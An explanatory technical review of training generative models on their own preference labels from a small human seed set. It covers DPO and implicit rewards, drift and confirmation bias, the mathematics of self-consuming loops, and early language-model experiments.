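# Training generative models on their own preference labels from a small human seed set

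## How a model is trained on its own preference labels

A generative model produces new text or images in response to a prompt. Pre-training on large collections of human writing or pictures makes its output fluent, but not necessarily helpful or pleasing. Developers therefore then add preference training, in which people pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt and developers adjust the model to make outputs like the chosen ones more probable. Collecting these comparisons takes time and money, and the datasets are usually large. For example, *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 851,293 usable pairs in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices between generated images.

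Since 2024, several research groups have tried to use far fewer human comparisons, from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands, and have the model supply the rest. The model samples its own outputs, labels which of them are better, trains on those labels, and repeats the process. People provide only the initial comparisons, and every later label extends their judgments to outputs that no person has compared. Correct labels make the small human set more useful, but the model also trains on any wrong labels and may repeat those errors with higher confidence in the next round.

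### The loop in order

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, describe a plain version of the loop for language models:

1. Researchers collect a seed set of human-labelled examples. Each example is a preference pair: one prompt and two outputs, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.
2. They train the starting model on the seed set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones.
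3. They take new prompts, with no outputs or labels attached.
4. The model samples two outputs for each prompt.
5. The model marks one of its two samples as preferred and the other as rejected. This is self-annotation.
6. The researchers train the model on the new pairs and return to step 3 with the updated model.

Steps 3 to 6 make one round. Other loops keep this order but change the details. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) samples four answers per prompt, and He and colleagues sample eight images. Loops that draw more than two samples pair the best with the worst and discard the rest. All three loops stop after two or three rounds.

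The seed set does not always consist of preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They use DPO only once the model has made its own preference pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from models that have already gone through full DPO training, so it shows how a loop can extend preference training but offers less evidence about how small a seed set can be.

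The model generates new answers in every round because old pairs compare answers that the updated model may rarely give. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that further DPO training on a fixed set of pairs gives a worse model than training on answers the current model has just produced.

### Reward models and DPO

The older route from human comparisons to a better model passes through a reward model, a separate network that gives each output a score. Researchers usually assume that the scores relate to human choices by the Bradley–Terry rule:

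P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two outputs, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Researchers fit r to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the model from before this training. A positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

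Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and then divides by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

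where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to output y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same output. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule uses the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

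L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The subscript θ denotes the parameters of the model being trained. y_w is the preferred output ("w" for winner), y_l is the rejected one ("l" for loser), and E is the average over all preference pairs. Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with larger updates for pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

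The loop depends on a by-product of this derivation. After DPO training, anyone who holds both the trained model and the reference model can compute a score for any output, including outputs that no person has seen:

r(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The implicit reward measures how much more probable preference training has made an output. Before preference training, the model is identical to its reference and gives every output an implicit reward of zero, so the score carries no information.

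*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, notes that the derivation of DPO drops a constraint, so DPO admits every solution of the problem the older route solves, plus some others. A model can minimize the loss by giving the rejected output zero probability while moving much of its probability to outputs that appear in no pair. This is a technical worry in ordinary preference training, but it may matter more in a loop, because the next round samples from the updated model.

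### Two ways for a model to label its own samples

The first way is to compute the implicit reward for both samples and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, as Kim and colleagues do. This requires only the probabilities, not a written verdict. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, does not give a convenient probability for the finished image. He and colleagues instead score an image by how much better the trained model predicts the added noise than the reference model does, averaged over ten random draws.

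The second way, model as judge, is to prompt the language model to grade answers in words. Yuan and colleagues give it a user's request, one answer and instructions to award up to five points in total for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model writes a short justification and a total. Because the totals vary between attempts, the researchers have it grade each answer three times and take the average, and they discard pairs with equal scores. The judge's training examples reflect human judgment, because the researchers kept a sample grading only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

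Kim and colleagues argue that using a language model as a judge works only when the model is large and already well aligned, since it must infer from instructions what people would prefer. The implicit reward depends less on the model's ability to interpret instructions, but it reflects whatever preference training has put into the model's probabilities, including unintended biases. The best-documented of these is a bias toward longer answers. When Chen and colleagues labelled samples with the plain implicit reward, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. A model trained on such pairs writes longer answers, and the next round starts from those. Chen and colleagues corrected the labels by subtracting a fixed penalty per character from each reward, which they tuned until the average length difference was close to zero (−21 characters).

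The two methods use different reference models for labelling. *Spread Preference Annotation* always uses the starting model, from before the seed round, while Chen and colleagues use the model from one round earlier. The log-ratio between the current model and the starting model is the sum of the changes made in all rounds so far, so every score in *Spread Preference Annotation* still includes the effect of the human seed labels. With a reference one round back, scores from the second round onwards contain only the changes from the latest round, in which the model learned mostly from self-made labels. Chen and colleagues also mix human pairs into each round, a practice known as replay, which restores some of the human signal.

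### A worked example

This example uses two sampled answers of similar length to the same prompt, with β = 0.1. The figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the trained model | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −47 | −41 |
| Difference | 5 | 1 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × difference) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

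Answer A has the higher implicit reward, so the model labels A as preferred and B as rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability that A is better is σ(0.5 − 0.1) = σ(0.4), or about 0.60. B is about seven times more probable than A under the trained model, but A has the higher reward because preference training raised its probability by a larger factor. A labelling rule based only on the trained model's log-probability, which *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) adopts for its mathematical analysis, would reverse the label. So would a length penalty of 0.01 per character if A were 50 characters longer than B, because the extra penalty of 0.5 would exceed A's lead of 0.4.

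The next training step discards the 0.60 probability that A is better. A preference pair records only which answer won, so plain DPO treats a narrow win like a certain one. At the start of the round, the trained model and its training reference are the same model, so every pair has equal weight. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of A by 3 and lowers that of B by 3. Against the original reference, A now has an implicit reward of 0.8 and B of −0.2, and the probability that A is better has risen from 0.60 to 0.73, although no person has looked at either answer. The round strengthens the model's judgment in the same way whether it was right or wrong. For this reason, Kim and colleagues soften the labels of their least confident pairs.

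### Drift, forgetting and self-confirmation

Three things can go wrong in such a loop, and one falling benchmark score will not tell them apart.

A model drifts when its preferences or outputs move away from what the human seed labels express, for example when it comes to favour long answers although the people who labelled the seed set did not. To detect drift, researchers need human preference pairs that come from the same source as the seed set but were never used for training, and they need to check the model's agreement with those pairs after every round. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) defines one such measure as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred output a higher log-probability than the rejected one. In a training loop, the sensible baseline is the model just after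 the seed round. It also makes sense to test the labelling rule itself on the same pairs, because the worked example shows that log-probability and implicit reward can disagree. The statistical distance between the current and starting models is a poor substitute for these checks, since a model can change a lot while still following the preferences in the seed labels.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability through further training. The same data-selection study measures it as the average score on general benchmarks (knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics) before preference training minus the average afterwards, so a positive number means a loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting more broadly, as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data. In a self-labelling loop, the model's ability to tell good outputs from bad deserves a separate test.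 Yuan and colleagues test it by having the model grade answers that people have already ranked, then counting how often the model and the people order a pair the same way. A labeller that has forgotten how to judge should move towards 50% agreement, the rate for random guessing. A labeller that has drifted can score below 50% on a particular kind of pair, such as those in which people chose the shorter answer, because it consistently disagrees with them.

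Self-confirmation means that the loop rewards what the model already favours, so its confidence rises whether or not it is right. Accuracy can stay level throughout, so detecting self-confirmation requires comparing confidence with correctness after each round. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) made this comparison for a simpler loop without preference labels, in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 3,000 questions and then trained on its own answers, five times over. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%. When the loop started from a version of the model adjusted so that average confidence matched accuracy, confidence ended 4.9 percentage points too high. Among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

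The effect is also easy to miss in their set-up, because the unadjusted model's average confidence was already 96.3%, which left little room for a rise, and the usual calibration error barely changed. They trace most of the sharpening to training twice on each answer, and the rest to a sampling rule that cuts off improbable words. Training once on unfiltered samples from a model's own distribution does not, on average, push the model in any direction. Preference labels are meant to make some samples more likely and others less likely, so the result of a preference loop depends on whether the labels favor the right samples.

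### Pseudo-labelling and confirmation bias

Researchers encountered much of this in image classification before they did in generative models. In semi-supervised learning, they have a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Pseudo-labelling has the classifier predict labels for the unlabelled images and then train on its predictions as if they were true. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed why the naive version fails. The network fits its own wrong predictions, grows more certain of them, and becomes harder to correct. They call this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels confirmation bias, and they tracked it by measuring how certain the network was on the images it misclassified. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, naive pseudo-labelling misclassified 11.4% of validation images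 when it started from 4,000 labelled images, and 52.4% when it started from 500. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that the bias becomes more severe as labels become scarcer. This is a concern for training loops whose main appeal is that they need only a small seed set.

Arazo and colleagues also found ways to reduce the error. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, a typical batch contained one labelled image. Requiring at least 16 per batch cut the error from 52.4% to 35.1%, and adding mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, cut it to 13.7%. Raising the minimum to 64 with mixup increased the error to 19.4%. Replay in preference loops is also based on the idea of keeping enough labelled examples in training.

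He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied pseudo-labelling to preferences in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. Their reward model labelled pairs of existing answers, and they kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, arguing that training on all of a model's own labels would return the same model. With the original labels for one sixteenth of the data, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 68.8% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, over three rounds. Training on all the original labels gave 86.2%. So confirmation bias does not make every loop of this kind fail. However, confidence filters do not always help. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of their model's answers, overconfidence grew faster than with a random half, though they ran that test only once. Preference loops add a further difficulty because the model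 both writes and labels the answers, so its errors can enter at both steps.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have studied these loops in several ways, and the designs answer different questions.

- Mathematical analyses ask what a loop must do under stated assumptions: whether it can improve at all, and where it settles. Their conclusions hold for the labelling rule they assume, which may not be the one that experimenters use.
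- Experiments from a small seed set, in language and image models, ask whether the final model beats the seed-trained one. They usually score outputs with another model, so a gain does not prove that the self-made labels matched human opinion.
- Agreement studies compare self-made labels with human labels on the same outputs. They can say how often a label is right, but a labeller's accuracy does not by itself predict the model that results from training on it.
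- Tests that change one ingredient, such as the share of human pairs in each round, ask which anchor prevents drift or forgetting.
- Long runs ask whether early gains last, level off or reverse.
- Direct comparisons hold the prompts and the training method fixed and change only the source of the labels. They bear most closely on whether self-made labels can replace people or a reward model.
- Developers' reports on production models tell which of these methods companies use at scale, though a production model passes through so many training stages that the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate.

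## What mathematical analyses predict

Each round of a self-labelling loop turns the model's current probabilities into new ones. If researchers fix the labelling rule and assume training reaches its goal, they can calculate where the probabilities end up after many rounds. The result depends heavily on the rule, and a case with only two answers shows why.

### One prompt, two answers

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. It uses one prompt with two possible answers, and people prefer answer A to answer B. Each round applies the exact solution behind DPO with the current model as the reference, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β).

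If the reward is the answer's log-probability under the current model π_t, the multiplier is a power of that probability, and the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With β = 1 the power is 2, so every round squares the odds of A against B. An answer at 60% has odds of 1.5, which grow to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6.

If the reward is the implicit reward, measured against the model π_0 from before the seed round, the update with the same β is

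π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × π_t(y) / π_0(y)

Each round doubles the total shift in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) since π_0. A seed set that moves the probability of A from 50% to 55% shifts the log-odds by 0.20, and three rounds increase the shift to 0.40, 0.80 and 1.61. The table gives the probability of A under both rewards.

| Reward | Before the seed round | After the seed round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
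|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | any | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Log-probability | any | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| Implicit reward | 50% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| Implicit reward | 50% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| Log-probability | 30% | 35% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| Implicit reward | 30% | 35% | 40% | 52% | 73% |

Under the log-probability reward, A wins only if its probability starts above 50%, so the seed set changes the outcome only when it moves that starting probability across 50%. Under the implicit reward, A wins if the seed set raised its probability, even if that probability is still low. The last two rows have the same starting model and seed set, but A ends at 1% in one and 73% in the other. The implicit reward does not protect against a misleading seed set, though, because a shift in the wrong direction grows just as fast.

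When the reference is the model from one round earlier, as in the loop of Chen and colleagues, each round adds the same step in log-odds instead of doubling the total. The seed that moved A from 50% to 55% then leads to 60%, 65% and 69% over the next three rounds.

These numbers assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the labels are graded, so the size of the reward difference counts. DPO would reach the same result if each label were drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Most real loops use yes-or-no labels in which the higher score always wins, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens. Exact optimization on such labels would take A from 51% to 100% in one round, but experimenters stop training long before that. The calculation therefore indicates the direction of change but is a poor guide to its speed. It also treats the prompt in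 isolation. In a real network, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, which is how a few thousand seed pairs can affect prompts that no person has labelled.

The log-probability loop can raise a model's average score on sampled answers without changing how it ranks the answers to any prompt. Suppose the loop runs on 100 prompts, and the preferred answer starts at 60% probability on 70 of them and at 40% on the other 30. Averaged over all the prompts, the chance that a randomly sampled answer is the preferred one rises from 54% to 58%, then 63%, then 68%. A test that samples answers would record a gain of about 14 points, but the model's most likely answer is the preferred one on the same 70 prompts at the start and at the end.

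### A guarantee about the most likely answer

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the log-probability case to a language model that trains on a finite number n of sampled pairs in each round. Its main quantity is the policy condition number ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model that chooses outputs):

κ_t = E[ 1 / π_t(y*_t(x) | x) ]

Here y*_t(x) is the most likely answer to prompt x after round t, and E is the average over prompts. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, κ is 2, and if that probability is 0.01, κ is 100. κ grows quickly with answer length. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9 in a 100-token answer, κ is at least about 38,000.

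The paper first proves a limit on what one round can do. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1/2 or less, since picking the likeliest token at each step may then miss that answer. On the hardest problems, every method has a failure rate of at least

√( κ_0 log|Π| / n )

up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. A model that spreads its probability thinly therefore needs a very large sample before one round can help reliably.

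The main theorem covers T rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

again up to logarithmic factors. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up, and c is the smallest probability that the most likely answer has on any prompt in any round. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ_0, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. The paper presents this as the reason self-rewarding works: repeated rounds wipe out the effect of a poor starting model and leave only the error floor 1/√c.

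The definition of c undermines that reading. In the February 2026 version, c is a minimum over all rounds including round 0, so the most likely answer has a starting probability of at least c on every prompt. κ_0 is an average of the inverses of those probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1/c. The term that decays is then never larger than the floor, even at T = 1, and any number of further rounds can at best halve the bound. If κ_0 is 10,000, the factor √κ_0 = 100 does fade, but c is at most 1/10,000, so the floor is also at least 100. A poor start therefore still weakens the guarantee, through c instead of κ_0. A corollary on the number of rounds needed to remove the starting model's influence has the same problem, because it makes that number proportional to log(cκ_0), which is zero or negative. In the proof, κ approaches a fixed point of at least 1 + 1/c, which is above κ_0, so the proof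 does not establish that κ falls.

This is a defect in the bound, and κ may well fall in practice. In the two-answer case, it drops from 1.67 to 1.04 over three rounds when the leading answer starts at 60%. But it drops by the same amount when the leading answer is B. The theorem concerns the probability of the model's own most likely answer and does not involve human preferences. The paper acknowledges that early rounds do not fit an external preference, yet it also describes the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The second row of the table is a counterexample to that description. The paper also cites experiments in which gains are large at first and then level off, as its formula suggests. That pattern is weak evidence, since gains from any process that pushes probabilities towards 100% must eventually shrink.

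### Sharpening, and the gap between generating and verifying

Whether it helps to make a model more confident in its most likely answer depends on how good that answer is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this question in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Self-training cannot add information to the model, so it can only improve the model by making existing knowledge easier to reach. The paper defines sharpening as any process that moves probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward, a score that the model computes without outside help. Its analysis uses the log-probability of the answer as the self-reward, but a written verdict from the model acting as judge also counts.

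Mathematical analyses locate a model's hidden knowledge in its ability to recognise correct answers, which is often better than its ability to produce them. Computational complexity gives a possible reason. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable complete answer is intractable in the worst case because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. A model can therefore draw many answers, score them and train on the best, so that a single draw can then give a result that previously took a lot of computation to find.

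A variant of the two-answer case shows how large the gap must be. Let p be the probability of A. The model draws two answers, a judge picks one, and the model trains by imitating the picks. Let v be the probability that the judge picks A when one draw is A and the other is B. The new probability of A is

p² + 2p(1 − p)v = p + p(1 − p)(2v − 1)

So A becomes more common whenever v is above 1/2. The judge only has to be right on more than half of the pairs where the two answers differ, and it does not have to be right more often than the generator. With v = 0.7, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 50%, 60% and 69% over three rounds. A judge that always picks the likelier answer has v = 0 here, because A starts out less likely, and makes A rarer. An average v above 1/2 does not guarantee improvement on every kind of pair. If the judge is right on 80% of pairs about facts and 40% of pairs about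 tone, the loop improves the facts and worsens the tone.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, which explains why good answers must already be fairly common. Huang and colleagues quantify this requirement for the log-probability reward with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/π(y*|x) under the starting model (the same quantity as κ_0). They prove that any method that only samples from the model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples nearly matches that limit. A variant of DPO with two samples per prompt has a similar guarantee, but it requires a clear margin between the best answer and the second best. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 2% of sets of two samples and 8% of sets of eight, so loops that draw so few samples mostly reinforce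 answers the model already gives often. The proofs leave open one way around the coverage limit, adding a bonus during training that makes the model explore unlikely answers.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether probable answers are good ones. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often gave higher accuracy than choosing the likeliest token at each step, and for one model on a mathematics test, correct answers were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved accuracy in a subset of cases. This is good evidence for reasoning tasks, where an answer is right or wrong, but it carries over less well to human preferences about style or helpfulness. For example, using total log-probability as the reward tends to favour short answers, because every extra token lowers it, while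 the implicit reward in the experiment of Chen and colleagues favoured long ones.

Sharpening also uses up the gap that drives it, because once nearly all draws are answers with a high self-reward, the judge has little left to choose between. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* reaches a related conclusion for loops in which an external reward, rather than the model itself, accepts or rejects each output. In these loops, better models get more outputs accepted, which gives them more training data in the next round. This feedback sustains improvement for a while, and the analysis also explains why improvement eventually levels off.

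### A fixed preference over many rounds

The mathematics is simpler when the preference stays fixed than when each new model relabels the data and so changes the preference. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the fixed case. It was motivated by image services such as Midjourney, which offer four pictures per request and let the user enlarge one. In the paper's model, users see K outputs and pick output x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), and developers train the next model only on the picks. The same equations describe self-annotation if a labeller trained on the human seed set stays frozen while a separate copy learns to generate. The reward r is then the labeller's score, including its errors.

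They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var is the variance across the current model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. Progress therefore depends on variety, and the process uses variety up. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. When K is very large, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same model as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty strength of β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty one tenth as strong as a single round, so a loop without an anchor gradually removes the restraint that ordinary preference training imposes.

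The final model preserves diversity only among the outputs that share the top reward. It produces these in the same proportions as the starting model and drops everything else. If the labeller scores the best poems and the best essays equally, their ratio stays the same, but if it scores the best essays even slightly higher, the poems disappear. The theorem assumes that the starting model produces top-scoring outputs with nonzero probability, because the loop cannot create outputs that the starting model never produces.

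Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images with their model and used simulated choices to select 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, so no class had an explicit advantage. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. This resembles self-confirmation, because rewarding confidence alone produced a preference that nobody had specified.

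### What a share of real data changes

Suppose now that each round trains on a mixture in which a share s consists of selected synthetic outputs and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data or samples from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r then stays above its starting level. They also bound the distance between the model and the reference data, provided that s is below 1/K. In terms of s, their bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

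KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ log( (1 − s) / (1 − sK) )

The condition arises because picking one output from K can multiply the probability of any output by at most K. If picks make up a share s of the training data that is less than 1/K, the combined factor sK is below one, and growth dies out instead of compounding.

Under the theorem, more than half of the training data must come from the reference when each choice is between two outputs, more than three quarters when it is among four, and more than seven eighths when it is among eight. A loop with a few thousand human examples and many more self-made pairs would fall short of these shares unless it repeated the human examples often. The condition is sufficient but probably stricter than necessary. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, selected synthetic images made up one third of the training data. The experiment kept 2,500 images out of 50,000, which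 is equivalent to choosing among about 20, and the theorem would then allow only 5% synthetic data. Even so, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose before it levelled off.

This kind of anchor limits gains as well as losses. If half of each round's data comes from a reference distribution in which A and B are equally common, then with the v = 0.7 judge, A settles at about 60% instead of climbing towards 100%. With a bad judge, v = 0.3, it settles at about 40% instead of falling towards zero. Real data without preference labels therefore protects variety but does not correct the labeller. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment, also on CIFAR-10, in which attackers deliberately made misleading choices. Real data pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount of it did not defend the model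 against the attack.

Synthetic data is less dangerous without any selection. Ferbach and colleagues extend an earlier proof that covered synthetic shares of up to one third. They show that a model returns to the best available fit if it starts close enough to it, and that the permissible synthetic share grows as that fit gets closer to the real data. Random sampling still causes losses in a finite dataset. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes these losses in simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. A form with frequency p is missing from a batch of M samples with probability (1 − p)^M, so a form that appears once in a thousand outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000. The form's expected frequency does not change, but if it is absent and the next model trains only on that batch, it is lost permanently.

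Sampling settings can also favor some answers over others, even without preference labels. A temperature (T) below 1 makes a language model choose likely tokens more often by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.7, an answer with a probability of 60% rises to 64%, 70% and 77% over three rounds. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, using small models that kept all earlier data and added new samples in each round. For one small language model, the error on held-out text grew about 90 times faster per round at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1.

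Keeping all the old data did not stop the decline, which seems to conflict with the results on mixing. The results probably differ because the share of real data differed. The simplest experiment by Benati and colleagues started with 20,000 real symbols and added 5,000 synthetic ones in each of 5,000 rounds, so real data ended up as less than 0.1% of the total. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the share of real data is the same in every round. The comparison suggests that replay in preference loops should keep a fixed proportion of human pairs in each round instead of letting their share shrink as synthetic pairs accumulate.

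### When the labeller changes with the model

In most self-labelling loops, the labeller is an updated model, so its preferences change along with the outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar situation in which the labellers are people whose tastes gradually shift towards what the model shows them. The paper represents each output as a list of features and the users' preferences as a direction in the space of those features. In every round, that direction moves partway towards the average output. A model that labels its own samples can be seen as an extreme case, though its preferences change through training rather than exposure.

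If the loop uses only selected synthetic outputs, it can end in as many states as there are distinct outputs. In each state, the model produces a single output, which the users have come to prefer. The loop converges to an output if that output starts with enough of the probability and the users' initial preferences are close enough to its features. Offering users more candidates per choice speeds up convergence. When preferences are fixed, the loop converges to the best available output, but when they shift, it can also converge to a mediocre one that had an initial advantage. The users' judgments at the end would not reveal the problem, because they would have come to prefer that output.

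Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the system has a single end state that it reaches from any starting point, so early accidents no longer matter. They also give a method for choosing the reference data and its share to preserve a required level of diversity at the lowest cost. The proof needs a very large share of reference data. It uses an upper bound on how much one round can magnify a difference between two models. When the parameter for the sharpness of users' choices equals 1, the bound is about 139, and an argument from this bound alone requires the synthetic share to stay below about 0.7%. The bound is loose, since it equals 6 even when users choose at random, where the true factor is 1. The existence of a threshold is therefore more useful to experimenters than its calculated value.

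In Riis's models, the writing system can look several words ahead before it chooses the next word, much as a judge sees a whole answer before scoring it. If selection favours what is already typical, the text gradually loses the longer patterns that made looking ahead useful, until a system without lookahead would write the same text. Those patterns can survive indefinitely if selection favours some independent standard of quality. As a judge, the log-probability reward clearly favours typical text. The implicit reward is less clear-cut because it favours whatever the seed labels made more likely, even if that is still unusual. These results are about very simple text models, and Riis does not claim that large language models follow the same equations.

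In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on KL divergence to SAIL, an existing method for language models, and prove that training then converges to the global optimum within a bounded range of parameters. This SAIL is unrelated to the image method of the same name by He and colleagues. The proof rules out one source of failure under these conditions, but the quality of the optimum still depends on the preference labels.

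### Predictions that experiments can test

The theories make different assumptions, and none of them models the full loop with a human seed set, yes-or-no labels and a large neural network. Several of their predictions are still specific enough to test.

- **Label accuracy by category.** After the seed round, researchers can measure how often the labeller agrees with people on pairs of the model's own outputs. Categories with agreement above 50% should improve and categories below 50% should get worse, even if the overall average is high.
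- **Reversed seed labels.** If researchers swap the preferred and rejected outputs in the seed set, a loop that labels with the implicit reward should amplify the reversed preference. A loop that labels with log-probability should respond much less, except on prompts where the swap changes which answer is most likely.
- **Sampled answers against most likely answers.** If a loop only sharpens, the average quality of sampled answers should rise while the model's ranking of candidate answers stays nearly the same. A large change in the ranking would mean that the loop has done more than sharpen.
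- **Number of candidates.** Drawing more outputs per prompt and keeping the best should bring faster gains and a faster loss of variety. It should also increase the share of human data that the loop needs to stay stable.
- **Constant or shrinking human share.** Two loops can use the same human pairs, one at a constant proportion and the other in a growing pile of synthetic pairs. Variety should level off in the first and keep falling in the second, most clearly at sampling temperatures below 1.
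- **Different starting points.** Without an anchor, small differences between seed-trained models should grow, so that repeated runs end with different preferences. With enough human data in every round, the runs should end close together.

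## Language model experiments that start from a small seed set

In 2024, three research groups tested small-seed loops on language models. All three used a before-and-after design: they trained a model on a seed set, measured it, ran the loop and measured it again. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers in words. Kim and colleagues labelled a model's answers with the implicit reward. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, had a reward model label pairs of answers that already existed. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who analysed sharpening.)

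| | Yuan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Huang, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main starting model | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Reward models built on Llama and Mistral |
| Seed set | 3,200 answers and 1,630 grading examples | 2,000 preference pairs | 15% of the reward-model training pairs |
| Answers to label | The model's own samples | The model's own samples | Existing answers |
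| Rounds after the seed | 2 | 3 | About 3 |
| Main test | Comparisons by GPT-4 | Comparisons by GPT-4 | Agreement with held-out labels |

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained three models in sequence. They trained the first to imitate examples in the seed set, drawn from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. This model answered new prompts and graded its own answers, producing 3,964 preference pairs, which they used to train the second model with DPO. The second model produced 6,942 pairs for training the third.

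The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The three models had win rates of 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44%. In early 2024, the third model, which started from a small public seed set, ranked above Claude 2 (17.19%) and one release of GPT-4 (15.76%) on the leaderboard. Those systems are now old, so the rise from the first model to the third is more informative than the ranking.

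Direct comparisons gave the same ranking. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 256 other prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. The second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without labels showing which model wrote them, and again preferred the later models by larger margins.

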